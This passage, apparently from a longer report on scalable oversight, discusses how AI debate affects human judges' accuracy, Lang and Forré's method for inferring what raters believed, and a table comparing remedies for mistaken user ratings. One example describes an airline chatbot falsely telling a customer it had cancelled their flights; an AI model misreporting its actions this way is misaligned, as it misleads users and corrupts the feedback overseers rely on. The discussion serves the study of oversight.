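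Confidence was a more useful sign of correctness after a debate than in Shekar and colleagues' experiment. When Carro and colleagues pooled judgments made after debates, 61.3% were correct overall, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. A developer could train only on the confident judgments, but would lose about 72% of the data.

A small AI model may not be able to judge the debates well enough to spare people the reading. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges without giving them any prior belief. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates, while some stronger models improved slightly.

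Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, also found that debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 better than a single adviser did. Among people who started with mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the adviser argued against their initial beliefs.

Few users will read 600 words of argument before clicking a thumbs-up, so debates are more practical for paid raters or for volunteers. And if a critic can find the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen, the developer would do better to have it check the reply before the user sees it than to have it help the user rate dangerous advice afterward.

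### Inferring what the user believed

A developer can also keep the same ratings and interpret them differently. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from a 2017 experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked as if it was holding the ball. They were wrong about the hand's position, but their approval still showed that they wanted it to grasp the ball. If the developer knows what the evaluators believed they saw, it can reward actual grasping.

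The earlier theory by Lang and colleagues described a rater's beliefs as probabilities over everything that might have happened. Lang and Forré think it more realistic that people judge by a smaller number of features. For each feature k, let b(k) be how far the rater believes it is present, t(k) how far it really is, and v(k) how much the rater values it. The rating and the true value are then

rating = Σ b(k) v(k) and true value = Σ t(k) v(k), summed over all features.

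Suppose a user cares only about kindness and correctness. They give 8 points to a kind reply and 6 to a curt one, and believe that both are correct. Kindness must then be worth 2 points to them and correctness 6. If the kind reply was wrong and the curt one was right, their true values are 2 and 6, so the developer should train the model to prefer the curt reply.

This calculation doesn't always have a single answer. Suppose the user believes that kind replies are always correct and curt ones always wrong, and gives kind replies 8 points and curt ones 0. Kindness could be worth 2 points and correctness 6, as before, but kindness could also be worth 6 and correctness 2. In the second case, a kind reply that is wrong would be better than a curt one that is right. No number of further ratings would show which values are right as long as the user kept believing that kindness and correctness go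 together.

Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that really occurs can be built by adding and scaling combinations that the rater believes they have seen. The second example doesn't meet this condition. The user has seen only replies that seemed both kind and correct, or neither, and the developer can't combine those to get a reply that is kind but wrong. A weaker condition is sometimes enough because the developer already knows something about the user's values.

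To use the method, a developer has to know which features the user cares about, what the user believed about each reply, and what was actually true of it. The user can't tell the developer what was actually true of the warfarin reply. The calculation will show that the user wanted safe advice and liked a friendly tone, which was already clear, but the developer will still need a pharmacist to find out that the advice was dangerous.

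The method is more promising when the developer can see something the user could not. If an airline's chatbot tells a customer that it has cancelled their flights, and the database shows that it hasn't, the developer knows both what the customer believed and what happened. The developer can then treat the customer's thanks as approval of a successful cancellation, not of a false report of one.

No developer can describe a user's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a less precise model is good enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from large language models' internal representations, which may already contain the concepts people use to judge answers. They present this as a preliminary proposal and report no experiments. They also assume that a reply's value is the sum of its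 features' values, which is doubtful if a kind tone is worth nothing in a reply that seriously harms someone.

### Which remedy suits which question

The remedies differ most in how they handle uncheckable answers, and in how much they cost.

| Remedy | Taste questions | Checkable answers | Uncheckable answers | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit ratings to style | Keeps nearly all useful ratings | Wastes good ratings unless the developer makes an exception | Keeps out users' mistakes but corrects nothing | Low | None |
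| Wait for consequences | Shows whether the user still likes the result | Reveals errors that users did not look for | Works if the consequences appear and someone records them | Low for returns, high for contacting users | Days to years, or none if simulated |
| Audit a random sample | Little use, as experts cannot overrule taste | Gives a precise average with the help of ratings | Gives a reliable average but finds few of the errors | High for each answer | Days or weeks |
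| Help people judge | Little use | Makes checking easier | Helps somewhat, but one-sided help can mislead | Moderate, mostly the reader's time | Minutes |
| Infer what the user believed | Little use | Useful if the user did not check | Shows what the user wanted, but the facts must come from elsewhere | Unknown, as the method is untested | None, once the facts are known |

Some of these remedies make up for one another's weaknesses. An expert who audited the dishwasher conversation using the product table would notice the cheaper model that the customer never heard about. A hospital record can show that advice an auditor thought sound caused someone to bleed. Sources and debates can help less specialised auditors with the easier cases, which leaves the pharmacists more time for questions about drugs.

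Combining remedies doesn't help if they share a source of error. If the same language model writes the advice, simulates its consequences, critiques it and selects the evidence, the same error about warfarin could affect every step. At least one check has to draw on something outside the model, such as a laboratory result, a trial or a person who knows the subject.
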